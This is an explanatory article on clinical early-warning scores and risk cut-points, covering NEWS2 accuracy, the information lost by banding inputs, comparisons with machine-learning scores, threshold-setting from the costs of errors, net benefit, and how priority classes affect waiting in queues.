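Much of the difference between the two hospitals comes from how the researchers counted. In Portsmouth, they reached 93% by counting NEWS as successful if any score in the last 24 hours reached 5. Staff take sick patients' vital signs often, so NEWS had many chances to reach that threshold. When Jarvis and colleagues picked one observation set at random from each stay, sensitivity was 70%. The Birmingham method better shows how well a single score identifies patients who could still benefit from intensive care and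 whom staff have not already noticed.

Pankhurst and colleagues also estimated the staff needed to answer alerts. If every score counted, a threshold of 5 would produce 37.6 alerts a day per 100 patients, all from 12.3 of those patients. At one hour per response, answering every alert would take 7.8 full-time clinicians per 100 patients, and answering only one alert per patient per day would take 2.6. Each extra 10 percentage points of sensitivity would roughly double the number of alerts, so moving the threshold does not solve the problem.

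### What the seven readings leave out

NEWS2 misses some cases for reasons other than grouping. Goodacre, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score version 2 (NEWS2)*, took a random sample of 4,000 adults who had a NEWS2 score at a Sheffield emergency department in 2022. They looked for patients who needed treatment that could not wait, rather than patients who died. Research nurses picked out possible cases, and two emergency specialists independently judged each one from the hospital records, without the NEWS2 chart.

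Of the 3,990 patients left after a few exclusions, 164 needed time-critical treatment. NEWS2 had an AUROC of 0.807 for this outcome and 0.865 for death within seven days, though the difference could be due to chance. Of the patients who needed time-critical treatment, 51.8% had a total score of 5 or more, and about a quarter of all patients with such a score needed it. Also flagging patients who scored 3 on any single measurement raised sensitivity to around 60% but produced more false alarms.

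The missed patients had certain problems in common. Of the 45 who needed emergency surgery, antibiotics for an open fracture, an insulin infusion or the straightening of a limb at risk, 37 scored 4 or less. A broken bone sticking through the skin is an emergency, but it may leave pulse, breathing and temperature almost normal. More precise readings would not help, because the system needs the fracture itself as an input. This is why the Royal College of Emergency Medicine advises against using an early-warning score as the only measure of urgency.

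Grouping may have contributed more to the false alarms. Patients who scored 5 or more without needing urgent treatment often had the maximum points for breathing rate, consciousness or extra oxygen. A patient on extra oxygen gets 2 points whether they receive a little or a lot.

### Grouping only the inputs to a model

*From Continuous Predictors to Clinical Thresholds* (Zihni, Cisek and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of grouping the inputs, because all of its models output probabilities. The study used the records of 3,017 stroke patients from a registry covering five European countries. Its machine-learning models predicted which patients would be dependent on others or dead 90 days after the stroke.

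One version of each model received measurements such as age, blood pressure and blood glucose as numbers, and the other received them as categories with cut-points from clinical guidelines and stroke research. Age, for example, became under 65, 65 to 79, or 80 and over. The idea came from an earlier study by the same team, in which eight of 12 stroke clinicians said that exact values added unnecessary detail because they thought in ranges.

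| Treatment | Patients | AUROC with numbers | AUROC with categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt to reopen the artery | 512 | 0.820 | 0.802 |
| Clot-dissolving drugs | 1,981 | 0.807 | 0.785 |
| Mechanical removal of the clot, with or without drugs | 524 | 0.812 | 0.797 |

The AUROC fell by 0.015 to 0.022 in all three groups. Only the fall in the middle row was statistically significant, and that group was nearly four times as large as either of the others. Zihni and colleagues overstate the case for the categories when they describe the two versions as equivalent for the other patients, because a small, similar loss in all three groups fits the results at least as well as a loss in only one.

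Among patients who received clot-dissolving drugs, sensitivity fell from about 39% to 32%, so the model with categories identified about seven fewer of every 100 patients who did badly. Specificity rose slightly, from 93.8% to 94.5%, so part of the drop in sensitivity may have come from the model predicting fewer bad outcomes at a fixed cut-point. The lower AUROC suggests that some of the drop was a real loss of information.

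The models also partly made up for the missing detail. Once blood glucose was in categories, it mattered less to the predictions and a diabetes diagnosis mattered more. Coarsening one input does less damage when others carry overlapping information. This may also help explain why Binary NEWS did so well.

### Comparison with machine-learning scores

Several machine-learning scores now predict deterioration better than NEWS. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared how well six scores predicted death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, using 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven Health System. At least one author is affiliated with AgileMD, which markets one of the scores, eCART.

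The AUROC was 0.895 for eCART, 0.831 for NEWS2, 0.829 for NEWS and 0.808 for the Epic Deterioration Index, an AI score that comes with a widely used American patient-record system. NEWS and NEWS2, which a nurse can complete without a computer, both did better than the Epic index.

The practical difference between eCART and NEWS was larger than one would expect from their AUROCs. At a cut-point matching the sensitivity of a NEWS total of 5, eCART would have raised alerts for 73,761 stays, compared with 115,301 for NEWS. Out of 16,693 deteriorations, eCART would have caught only 66 fewer than NEWS. Its warnings came later, though, at a median of 22 hours before the event instead of 31.

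Later studies had similar results. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the Yale study, reported an AUROC of 0.834 for eCART and 0.766 for NEWS across 1.77 million past admissions. When eCART ran live on 205,946 new admissions, its AUROC was 0.828, compared with 0.767 for NEWS. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (July 2026) tested an AI score at a Korean hospital. The score had a sensitivity of 59%, compared with 38% for NEWS, while keeping specificity above 95%.

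Better prediction does not guarantee better care. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* cites a Cochrane review, which found that introducing early-warning scores together with rapid response teams did not consistently benefit patients.

### How much of the gap comes from grouping

eCART uses 97 inputs, including laboratory results, age and trends over time, so its lead over NEWS cannot all be due to grouping. Two other studies come closer to a fair comparison, because they gave their models only the kinds of bedside observation that NEWS uses.

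*Machine Learning Models Versus the National Early Warning Score System* (Lashen, St John and colleagues, 2023) used the same seven readings as NEWS, but not its cut-points, at a hospital in Abu Dhabi. *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration* (Gonem, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) studied patients with respiratory disease in Nottingham, using finer detail, such as six levels of extra oxygen instead of yes or no, and adding trends from earlier readings.

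| Study | What the model received | NEWS or NEWS2 | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lashen and colleagues | The same seven readings, ungrouped | 0.682 | 0.778 | 0.096 |
| Gonem and colleagues | Bedside observations in finer detail, with trends | 0.857 | 0.906 | 0.049 |
| Edelson and colleagues | Vital signs, laboratory results, trends and more | 0.829 | 0.895 | 0.066 |
| Churpek and colleagues (2025) | Vital signs, laboratory results, trends and more | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.068 |

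Grouping may not explain the whole gap in the Abu Dhabi result, even though the gap is largest where the model had no extra data. Lashen and colleagues trained their models on patients from the hospital where they tested them, whereas the points in NEWS came from Britain. Their best model could also learn combinations, such as a fast pulse being more worrying when blood pressure is low, which a sum of points cannot represent.

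Their simplest model, a logistic regression that gave each ungrouped reading a single weight, had an AUROC of only 0.654, worse than NEWS. Very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous, but a single weight cannot represent that, so the model learned almost nothing from temperature. The bands in NEWS give points at both extremes. Well-placed coarse bands can therefore predict better than exact readings in a model that cannot represent how those readings relate to risk.

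The American study *Multicenter Comparison of Machine Learning Methods and Conventional Regression* (2016) found the same pattern in 269,999 admissions. Given the same vital signs, laboratory values and patient characteristics, a model that fitted straight lines had an AUROC of 0.74, one that fitted curves had 0.77, and the best machine-learning model had 0.80. Changing only the method raised the AUROC by up to 0.06, about as much as eCART's lead over NEWS.

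*The value of vital sign trends for detecting clinical deterioration* (Churpek, Adhikari and Edelson, 2016) found that adding trends to a model that used only current vital signs raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.78. The slope of recent readings and the lowest recent value helped most, while the change since the previous reading made predictions slightly worse on average. If trends add a similar amount in Nottingham, they explain most of the 0.049 gap there, leaving perhaps 0.01 for finer detail and everything else.

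The stroke study gives the clearest estimate of the loss from grouping alone, about 0.02, because both versions used the same patients, other inputs and type of model. If grouping vital signs causes a similar loss, it accounts for somewhat less than a third of eCART's lead of almost 0.07, and the rest comes from extra data, trends and a more flexible model. This estimate is rough because it applies a figure from one disease to another setting, and the Abu Dhabi result is consistent with a larger share. A direct test would refit the points in NEWS to one set of patients and compare the result with a flexible model that used the same patients' current readings ungrouped.

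None of these figures includes the information lost to banding, because the AUROCs for NEWS and eCART come from the full scores, which run from 0 to 20 and from 0 to 100. In practice, hospitals cut both scores into bands. Edelson and colleagues used eCART cut-points of 94 for moderate risk and 97 for high risk. Their figures imply that, within a day, a deterioration followed 0.5% of observations below 94, about 8% of those between the two cut-points, and 23% of those at 97 or above.

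## Action thresholds and when a category loses nothing

A hospital that cuts eCART scores at 94 and 97 discards most of the detail in the score, but a doctor deciding whether to visit a patient may not need it. She needs to know whether the risk is high enough to justify the visit. If a cut-point is at exactly that risk, the category is as useful to her as the score. Whether the cut-point is in the right place depends on what she stands to gain or lose by going.

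### From the costs of errors to a threshold

Suppose a ward nurse is deciding whether to call a senior doctor. If the patient is going to deteriorate and the nurse does not call, the delay does 20 units of harm that a call would have prevented. If the patient is not going to deteriorate, a call wastes 1 unit of staff time and attention. For a patient whose probability of deterioration is p, the expected cost of waiting is 20p and the expected cost of calling is 1 − p. Calling is better when

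20p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/21, or about 4.8%

At a risk of 4%, the expected loss is 0.80 for waiting and 0.96 for calling, so the nurse should wait. At 6%, it is 1.20 for waiting and 0.94 for calling, so the nurse should call.

If acting brings a benefit B to a patient who needs it and does harm H to a patient who does not, the action threshold is H/(H + B). The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this rule in 1975. Only the ratio of H to B matters, so they can be measured in any shared unit, such as deaths, money or years of life.

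Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, apply the formula to ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They put a woman's chance of death or severe illness at 95% if her cancer goes undetected and 15% if it is found and treated. The benefit of detection is therefore 80 percentage points. Operating on a benign tumour carries a 5% chance of severe harm, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

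The threshold that misclassifies the fewest patients in the same data is 31%, but choosing it on that basis treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad. At 6%, the model detects 98% of cancers and correctly clears 61% of benign tumours. At 31%, it detects 88% and clears 85%. Since 41% of the women had cancer, moving from 6% to 31% would spare about 142 of every 1,000 women a needless operation but miss about 41 more cancers. Under Wynants and colleagues' assumptions about the harm from each error, about 33 more women would die or become severely ill because of a missed cancer, and about seven fewer because of needless surgery.

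*Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* attributes the disagreement between published "optimal" cut-points for three measures, including peak oxygen consumption, almost entirely to differences in the patients' average values, which have no bearing on what a doctor should do.

Few hospitals have reliable figures for B and H. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking how many unnecessary operations someone would accept to find one cancer. An answer of 16 gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 16), which is 6% again. A more cautious person might accept 99, which gives 1%. They recommend testing a model over a range of answers.

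Every cut-point implies a judgment about how many needless calls are acceptable to avoid missing one outcome, even if nobody made that judgment explicitly. At the Portsmouth rate, the single-reading rule in NEWS leads to nearly 1,000 extra calls for each extra outcome detected. A hospital that keeps the rule at that rate is acting as if missing one outcome were at least as bad as making that many needless calls.

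The threshold applies to a patient's overall risk. According to the list at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the ideal cut-point for any one measurement depends on the values of all the others. A pulse of 105 might put a frail 85-year-old with low blood pressure above the 4.8% threshold but leave a healthy 25-year-old far below it. NEWS2 gives both patients one point for that pulse.

### Net benefit

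AUROC cannot determine which model or grouping is best for a decision because it ignores the consequences of errors. A paper on confidence intervals, also titled *Decision curve analysis*, describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One had a higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated, so a doctor could not tell from these facts which model to use.

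Vickers and Elkin proposed a solution in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They reasoned that the probability at which a patient would choose treatment shows how the patient weighs the two errors. **Net benefit** uses this to put both errors on one scale. If t is the action threshold,

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) ÷ cases assessed

For the ward nurse, t/(1 − t) is 1/20, so 20 needless calls cancel out one useful call. In the worked example, the medium and high bands contain 250 patients, of whom 35 deteriorate and 215 do not. If the nurse calls the doctor for all 250, the net benefit is 35 − 215/20, or about 24.3 per 1,000 patients. That is equivalent to finding 24.3 deteriorating patients with no needless calls.

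*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* says the comparison should include treating everyone and treating nobody. Calling the doctor to all 1,000 patients has a net benefit of only 2.5, and calling the doctor to none has a net benefit of 0.

With the original seven scores, the nurse would call for the same 250 patients, because nobody in the example has a risk between 4.8% and the 5% cut-point. The bands therefore lose nothing for this decision. The hospital could even merge the medium and high bands and still lose nothing, although the two remaining groups keep less than half of the variance in predicted risk.

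### Three categories, with a test in the middle

One yes-or-no decision needs only two categories. Pauker and Kassirer later gave a reason for three in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Doctors can often do a test before deciding, so they have three options: withhold treatment, test and follow the result, or treat without testing. A "testing" threshold and a "test-treatment" threshold separate these options.

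Suppose the nurse can order a blood test before calling the doctor. It misses 10% of patients who will deteriorate and gives a false alarm for 20% of those who will not. It costs 0.2 units, a fifth of the cost of a needless call. The expected costs of the three options are then:

| Predicted risk | Wait | Test first | Call now | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.99 | Wait |
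| 4% | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.96 | Test |
| 6% | 1.20 | 0.51 | 0.94 | Test |
| 10% | 2.00 | 0.58 | 0.90 | Test |
| 18% | 3.60 | 0.72 | 0.82 | Test |
| 25% | 5.00 | 0.85 | 0.75 | Call |
| 50% | 10.00 | 1.30 | 0.50 | Call |

To find the exact thresholds, write c for the cost of the test, m for the share of deteriorating patients it misses and f for its false-alarm rate. Setting the cost of testing equal to the cost of waiting, and then to the cost of calling, gives

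testing threshold = (c + fH) / ((1 − m)B + fH) = 0.4/18.2 ≈ 2.2%

test-treatment threshold = ((1 − f)H − c) / ((1 − f)H + mB) = 0.6/2.8 ≈ 21%

Outside this range, the test is unlikely to change the decision often enough to be worth doing. If a patient at 1% tests positive, the risk rises only to about 4.3%, which is too low to justify a call. If a patient at 50% tests negative, the risk falls only to about 11%, and the nurse should still call.

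In this model, "medium" means that the risk is in the range where testing is worthwhile. The hospital's cut-points at 5% and 20% nearly match that range, but they put the 250 patients with a 4% risk in the low band, where nobody would test them. Moving the lower cut-point to about 2% would correct that, and the three bands would then keep all the information needed for this three-way decision.

A more expensive or less accurate test narrows the middle zone. If this blood test cost more than two-thirds as much as a needless call, it would not be worth doing for anyone, and two categories would be enough. An expert's review can also serve as the test, provided that its cost includes the expert's time.

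The 2026 American guideline on blood lipids has a similar structure. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, describe four bands of ten-year risk of disease such as heart attack and stroke. Doctors mainly give lifestyle advice below 3% and prescribe high-intensity statins at 10% or more. If the decision is uncertain for a patient in between, they can scan the coronary arteries for calcium and reclassify the patient. The guideline matches the model only loosely, because it already recommends a statin from 5%, but the scan can change the treatment, as a test in the middle zone must.

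### A second user with a different threshold

Suppose a critical care team uses the same screen as the ward nurse. The team's visits take longer and keep it from sicker patients, so its action threshold is 15%. At that threshold, the team considers missing one patient about as bad as making 5.7 needless visits, and each false positive subtracts 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, from its net benefit.

| Patients who get a call or visit | Number | Deteriorate | Net benefit per 1,000, nurse (4.8%) | Net benefit per 1,000, team (15%) |
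|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and high bands | 250 | 35 | 24.3 | −2.9 |
| Scores of 18% or more | 90 | 23 | 19.7 | 11.2 |
| High band only | 40 | 14 | 12.7 | 9.4 |

With the scores, the team would visit the 90 patients at 18% or more and achieve a net benefit of 11.2. If it had only the bands, its best option would be to visit just the high band, which would give a net benefit of 9.4. Visiting both the high and medium bands would be worse than visiting nobody.

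The whole difference comes from the 50 patients at 18%, whom the team should visit but cannot distinguish from the rest of the medium band. The loss for each mishandled patient is the distance between the patient's risk and the threshold t, divided by 1 − t. That is 0.03/0.85 per patient, or about 1.8 for all 50. Mistakes about patients close to the threshold therefore add little loss, and a slightly misplaced cut-point matters little unless many patients are on the wrong side of it.

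The hospital could add a cut-point at 15%, but other users might need others. A five-level scale has only four cut-points, and a single level may guide the triage nurse, the senior doctor, the bed manager and the critical care team. Sharing one scale is convenient, but it makes it likely that some of these people are using a cut-point that suits somebody else's decision.

Patients can have their own thresholds too. Wynants and colleagues therefore prefer a continuous risk when doctor and patient decide together, for example when counselling couples about their chances of pregnancy. They accept risk bands tied to recommended actions in emergency medicine, where staff have little time to deliberate. Lack of time is a good reason to use bands when one team takes one action, but it becomes a weaker reason as more teams rely on the same band.

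### A new finding

More information nearly always arrives after triage. If a blood result that the model did not use comes back with a likelihood ratio of 3, the patient's odds are multiplied by 3. A risk of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, which become 3 to 9, or a risk of 25%.

| What the reader knew | Risk before the result | Risk after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 6% | 16% |
| Score | 10% | 25% |
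| Score | 18% | 40% |
| "Medium" only | 10% on average | 25% on average |

A doctor who knows only "medium" will estimate a 25% risk for all three patients. If the threshold for moving a patient to intensive care is 20%, the doctor will unnecessarily move the patient whose risk is 16%. If the threshold is 30%, the patient whose risk is 40% will stay on the ward.

Even the ward nurse, who at first lost nothing by using the bands, now makes mistakes. Suppose the result is reassuring, with a likelihood ratio of one third. The average risk in the medium band falls from 10% to 3.6%, below the nurse's threshold of 4.8%, so the nurse cancels the call for any medium patient with this result. But a patient who started at 18% still has a risk of 6.8%, which is above the threshold, so the doctor should come.

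These calculations assume that the blood test result is equally informative at every level of risk and is new evidence. If the model had already used the result, multiplying by its likelihood ratio would count the same evidence twice. A hospital can avoid the arithmetic by feeding the result into the model and displaying the updated band.

### Costs and base rates that change

The ward's threshold of 4.8% depends on counting a needless call as 1 unit of harm. On a night when the only senior doctor is covering three wards, a needless call might do 3 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 3/23, or 13%. The cut-point at 5% is then too low, and the nurse has much the same problem as the critical care team. A limit on places can also raise the threshold. In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues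 (2025) simulated a heart disease prevention programme that had to raise its cut-point from 10% to about 18% because it could accept only 30% of patients.

When the outcome becomes more or less common, the action threshold stays the same because the costs have not changed, but the same score may correspond to a different risk. Suppose an outbreak doubles every patient's odds of deterioration and nobody recalibrates the model. A patient with a displayed risk of 4% now has a true risk of 7.7%. All 250 patients with that score need a call, but they are all in the low band. The hospital could correct this by lowering the cut-point on the old score to about 2.4%, but only if it still has the scores.

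Replacing the model can have the same effect. The 2026 lipid guideline adopted the PREVENT risk equations. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026) reports that PREVENT's estimates are about 40–50% lower than those from the old equations. The guideline now lets clinicians consider statins from a predicted risk of 3%, which covers about as many US adults as 5% did under the old equations. If the guideline had kept the cut-point at 5%, many people would have dropped out of the treatment group with no change in their health.

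Experts also disagree about the benefits and harms used to set thresholds. Wynants and colleagues report that one American guideline lowered its thresholds for preventing heart disease in 2013 and that a later one, from a different body, raised them. Writing in 2019, Wynants and colleagues thought the thresholds then in use were still too low, citing detailed analyses of benefits and harms. The 2026 guideline bases its 3% threshold on trials in which the benefit of statins exceeded the potential harm at that level of risk. Someone who sees only "borderline" on a screen cannot apply a different view of the harms.

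### Jumps in care at a cut-point

If staff respond to bands, two nearly identical patients on either side of a cut-point may receive very different care. Because the patients are otherwise so similar, researchers can measure the effect of the care by checking for a sudden jump in treatment or outcomes at the cut-point. This method is called **regression discontinuity**.

The best-known medical example is birth weight. Doctors classify babies under 1,500 grams as having very low birth weight, and American guidelines recommend admitting all of them to neonatal intensive care. A baby of 1,490 grams is hardly frailer than one of 1,510 grams. Yet in a 2010 study of US births from 1983 to 2002, Almond, Doyle and colleagues found that babies just under the line had hospital costs about $4,000 higher than babies just over it and were about one percentage point less likely to die within a year.

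Barreca, Guldi and colleagues (2011), in *Saving Babies?*, showed that the mortality estimates changed considerably when they left out babies recorded at almost exactly 1,500 grams. Staff often round weights, so unusually many babies are recorded at 1,500 grams, and those babies may differ from others of similar weight. Almond and colleagues replied that the estimated effect was smaller without these babies but still large.

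In *The Returns to Early-life Interventions for Very Low Birth Weight Children*, Chyn, Gold and Hastings (2019) took account of this criticism by leaving out babies within three grams of the 1,500-gram line. They followed children from 2,726 Rhode Island births between 1,300 and 1,700 grams. Children born just under the line received more intensive hospital care, and their school test scores were later 0.34 standard deviations higher than those of children born just over it. They were also 17.1 percentage points more likely to go to college, and by age 14 the state had spent about $67,000 less on them through social programmes. The sample was too small to confirm or rule out the effect on mortality.

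These results also suggest that the cut-point is in the wrong place. At a correctly placed action threshold, the expected benefit of acting equals its expected harm and expense, so moving a patient across the line should make little difference overall. A gain this large, for about $4,000 in extra hospital costs, suggests that many babies somewhat heavier than 1,500 grams would also benefit from the extra care. The size of the gain is uncertain because the estimates come from one small state. The evidence for a jump in care is stronger than the evidence for any particular effect on survival.

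A similar jump appears with an AI score. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) studied four general medical units where a high enough score on the Epic Deterioration Index triggered an alert and a joint response by nurses and doctors. In the main analysis of 963 patients, the intervention reduced escalations of care by 10.4 percentage points at the cut-point. Escalations included calls to the rapid response team, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests.

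The alert seems to have helped, which would mean that patients just below the cut-point missed that benefit. Lowering the cut-point might help more of them, if staff could handle the extra alerts. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the benefit could be very small. Some of the apparent benefit may also reflect a change in who responds, since a ward team that has already reviewed a patient may have less reason to call the rapid response team.

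### Setting cut-points from costs

Given a calibrated probability and an agreed ratio of H to B, the cut-point is H/(H + B), so nobody needs to search the data for it. Setting cut-points for a points-based checklist is harder, because the points and cut-points together determine each patient's band, and both usually have to be whole numbers so that staff can add up the score.

*Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment* (Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that chooses a risk score's points and cut-points together. It searches for the combination with the lowest total penalty for putting patients in the wrong band. The penalty grows with the number of levels between the assigned band and the correct one, and it is larger for under-triage than for over-triage. A hospital can add its own limits, such as a maximum number of high-risk patients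 in the low band.

The main difficulty is finding out which band a patient should have been in. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues studied falls at three Johns Hopkins hospitals, where 82% of the patients in the study had intensive precautions, such as bed alarms, and did not fall. Nobody knows whether the precautions prevented a fall or were unnecessary. The researchers therefore trained the method only on patients who fell, labelled high risk, and patients who neither fell nor had such precautions, labelled low risk. Because no patients were labelled medium risk, the best solution might have eliminated the medium band, so the method requires a minimum gap between the cut-points.

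In the falls study, the researchers kept the existing cut-points and changed only the points for each risk factor. New cut-points would have required revising care protocols, guidelines and quality measures across the health system. The work of making such revisions is a practical reason why cut-points often stay in use after the trade-offs that justified them have changed.

| Result on patients not used for training | Old points | New points |
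|---|---|---|
| Patients who fell and were in the high band | 26 of 88 | 42 of 88 |
| Patients who fell and were in the low band | 11 of 88 | 11 of 88 |
| Low-risk patients in the low band | 71% | 84% |

Under the new points, many patients who had fallen moved from the medium band to the high band, but just as many remained in the low band. The new points also changed what the old cut-points mean. The points for all risk factors now add up to 65 instead of 49, and altered awareness alone rose from 1 point to 13. Since the high band starts above 13, a patient with altered awareness now needs only one more point to reach it. Scores also rose among patients with intensive precautions, who are the great majority, so the high band could become much larger in practice.

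Ganjkhanloo and colleagues set the penalty for under-triage at three times the penalty for over-triage, but they also weighted the data so that the 349 patients in the training set who fell counted as much in total as the 6,365 low-risk patients. Each patient who fell therefore carried about 18 times the weight of a low-risk patient. With the 3-to-1 ratio included, the penalty for rating a patient who fell one level too low was about 55 times the penalty for rating a low-risk patient one level too high. A hospital that wanted a true ratio of 3 to 1 would need different weights, and might end up with different points.

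## Who is seen first when places are limited

Even when a hospital sets its cut-points carefully, it can have more patients above them than its staff can see. Someone then has to decide who goes first, but a risk band doesn't show which patients within it are at higher risk. Hospitals commonly see these patients in order of arrival, which usually has little to do with risk.

### Ninety reviews for 1,000 patients

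Suppose senior doctors can review only 90 of the 1,000 patients in the worked example. If they work down the list by score, they see the 16 patients at 50%, the 24 at 25% and the 50 at 18%. Of these, 8 + 6 + 9 = 23 will deteriorate. The critical care team would choose the same 90 patients to maximise its net benefit.

If the doctors have only the bands, they see all 40 patients in the high band, of whom 14 will deteriorate. They use the other 50 reviews on the first patients to arrive from the 210 in the medium band. If arrival order is unrelated to risk, about 10% of those 50 will deteriorate, which adds five patients for a total of 19. The doctors therefore miss four more patients who will deteriorate, for the same number of reviews.

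| Reviews available | Deteriorating patients found by score | By band, then arrival | By arrival alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 14 | 14 | 2 |
| 90 | 23 | 19 | 4.5 |
| 150 | 29 | 25 | 7.5 |
| 250 | 35 | 35 | 12.5 |

Sorting by band finds as many patients as sorting by score when the reviews run out exactly at a cut-point, as they do at 40 and 250. Between those numbers, it finds fewer because patients in the same band are tied. Even so, the bands provide most of the improvement over arrival order. With 90 reviews, arrival order would find 4.5 patients, the bands 19, and the scores 23.

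A hospital could recover those four by having the computer sort the patients within each band by score, while staff still see only the bands. But the calculation assumes that a patient either gets a review or does not. In an emergency department, most patients who are not seen first are seen later, and moving one patient up the list makes others wait longer.

### More levels when every minute costs the same

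Argon and Ziya (2009), in *Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities*, modelled this kind of queue, with triage nurses as their main example. Customers belong to one of two types, one of which should have priority. Nobody can observe a customer's type directly, but each customer gives a signal, which in most of the paper is the probability that they belong to the priority type. The aim is to minimise the average cost of waiting.

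When the harm from waiting grows linearly, so that the tenth minute does as much harm as the first, adding priority classes always reduces it. Serving whoever has the highest signal first reduces it more than any finite number of classes does.

For example, suppose each minute of waiting does 10 units of harm to a patient who will deteriorate and 1 unit to anyone else. The expected harm per minute is then 2.62 units for a patient at 18% risk and 1.54 for a patient at 6%. If each review takes ten minutes, seeing the patient at 18% first prevents 10.8 units of expected harm. If both patients are in the same medium band and are seen in order of arrival, the higher-risk patient goes first only if they arrived first. A new cut-point between the two risks would always put the higher-risk patient first. Because each minute does the same harm however long a patient has already waited, no later delay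 can cancel this benefit.

Van der Zee and Theil (1961), in *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification*, recommended adding a "mixed" group for customers whose probability of belonging to the first group lies within a certain interval. A queue can therefore give patients of uncertain type a middle rank, although this doesn't resolve the uncertainty.

### Why strict ranking fails when long waits are worse

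Argon and Ziya also simulated a quadratic penalty for waiting, under which doubling the wait quadruples the penalty. Serving people in order of signal, highest first, then performed poorly, while sorting them into two classes performed well.

The reason is what happens to the people at the bottom. Take one doctor who is busy 90% of the time, with patients arriving at random and reviews that average ten minutes but vary widely (an exponential distribution). A new arrival finds on average nine minutes of the current review still to run, counting the times when the doctor is free as zero. Standard formulas for priority queues, which go back to Cobham's work in 1954, give the average wait for each group:

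- everyone, in arrival order: 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90 minutes
- the top fifth by score, if they have priority as a class: 9/(1 − 0.18) = 11 minutes
- the other four-fifths: 9/((1 − 0.18)(1 − 0.9)) = 110 minutes
- under strict ranking, a patient with a share x of all arrivals ranked above: 9/(1 − 0.9x)² minutes

For the lowest-ranked patient, x is 1 and the average wait is 900 minutes, or 15 hours. Almost everyone who arrives during those hours is seen before that patient.

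| Order of service | Top fifth | Middle 70% | Bottom tenth | Average squared wait (arrival order = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 90 min | 90 min | 90 min | 1.0 |
| Top fifth first, then the rest | 11 min | 110 min | 110 min | 1.2 |
| Highest score first | 11 min | 58 min | 474 min | 6.9 |

The average wait over all patients is 90 minutes in every row, because the doctor works at the same speed and reviews take equally long for all groups. Strict ranking gives the top fifth the same average wait as two classes do, but it nearly halves the wait for the middle group and makes the bottom tenth wait almost eight hours. If harm grows in proportion to waiting time, this is an improvement, since the middle patients are more likely to be urgent than those at the bottom. If harm grows with the square of waiting time, the very long waits at the bottom can outweigh all the gains for higher-ranked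 patients, and some of the patients at the bottom are urgent cases with misleadingly low scores. Two classes avoid the longest of these waits because the doctor sees patients within each class in order of arrival.

Ouyang, Argon and Ziya (2021), in *Assigning Priorities (or Not) in Service Systems with Nonlinear Waiting Costs*, proved that when the harm from waiting grows quadratically with the length of the wait, serving people in order of arrival is sometimes better than giving priority to either of two known types. In the example above, if the top fifth were all urgent and the rest were not, putting urgent patients first would be better only if a wait harmed an urgent patient more than about 2.1 times as much as it harmed someone else. If harm grew linearly, any difference would be enough.

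If all reviews take equally long, the required ratio approaches (2 − p)/(1 − p) as the doctor's workload approaches capacity, where p is the share of patients with priority. This limit is 2.25 when 20% of patients have priority and 6 when 80% do. Making the remaining patients wait for everyone in the top band is therefore harder to justify when a hospital puts more patients in that band.

Nobody knows exactly how the harm from waiting grows over time in an emergency department. Ouyang and colleagues cite a study of four large Canadian departments in which decision-makers treated each further minute of waiting as worse than the last for critical patients, which favours the quadratic model. They also note that researchers have a poor understanding of how delay affects survival.

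If long waits do become steadily worse, patients should be sorted by waiting time as well as by score or band. Van Mieghem (1994) derived a rule for doing this. Whenever the doctor is free, the rule takes the harm that another minute's delay would do to the longest-waiting patient in each class, multiplies it by the speed at which the doctor can treat that class, and selects the class with the highest resulting index. Suppose the harm from waiting t minutes is 4t² for an urgent patient and t² for a routine one. The next minute then adds about 8t and 2t respectively. If review times are equal, an urgent patient who has waited 20 minutes has an index of 160 and a routine patient who has waited 90 minutes has an index of 180, so the routine patient goes first. An extension of this rule was the other policy that did well in Argon and Ziya's simulation. It needs each patient's waiting time, which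 a computer can easily track, and an agreed curve for how harm grows with waiting, which is a clinical judgement.

### How much two levels can achieve

More levels always help under linear costs, but the gain may be small. *Scheduling with Service-Time Information* (Chen and Dong, 2021) compares a two-class rule with complete rankings in a queue where the scheduler knows how long each job will take. The two-class rule serves jobs below a certain length first, and each class runs in order of arrival. The table gives the average number of customers in the system.

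| How busy the server is | Arrival order | Two classes | Shortest job first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.00 | 2.68 | 2.31 |
| 90% | 9.00 | 4.76 | 3.78 |
| 95% | 19.00 | 8.19 | 5.95 |

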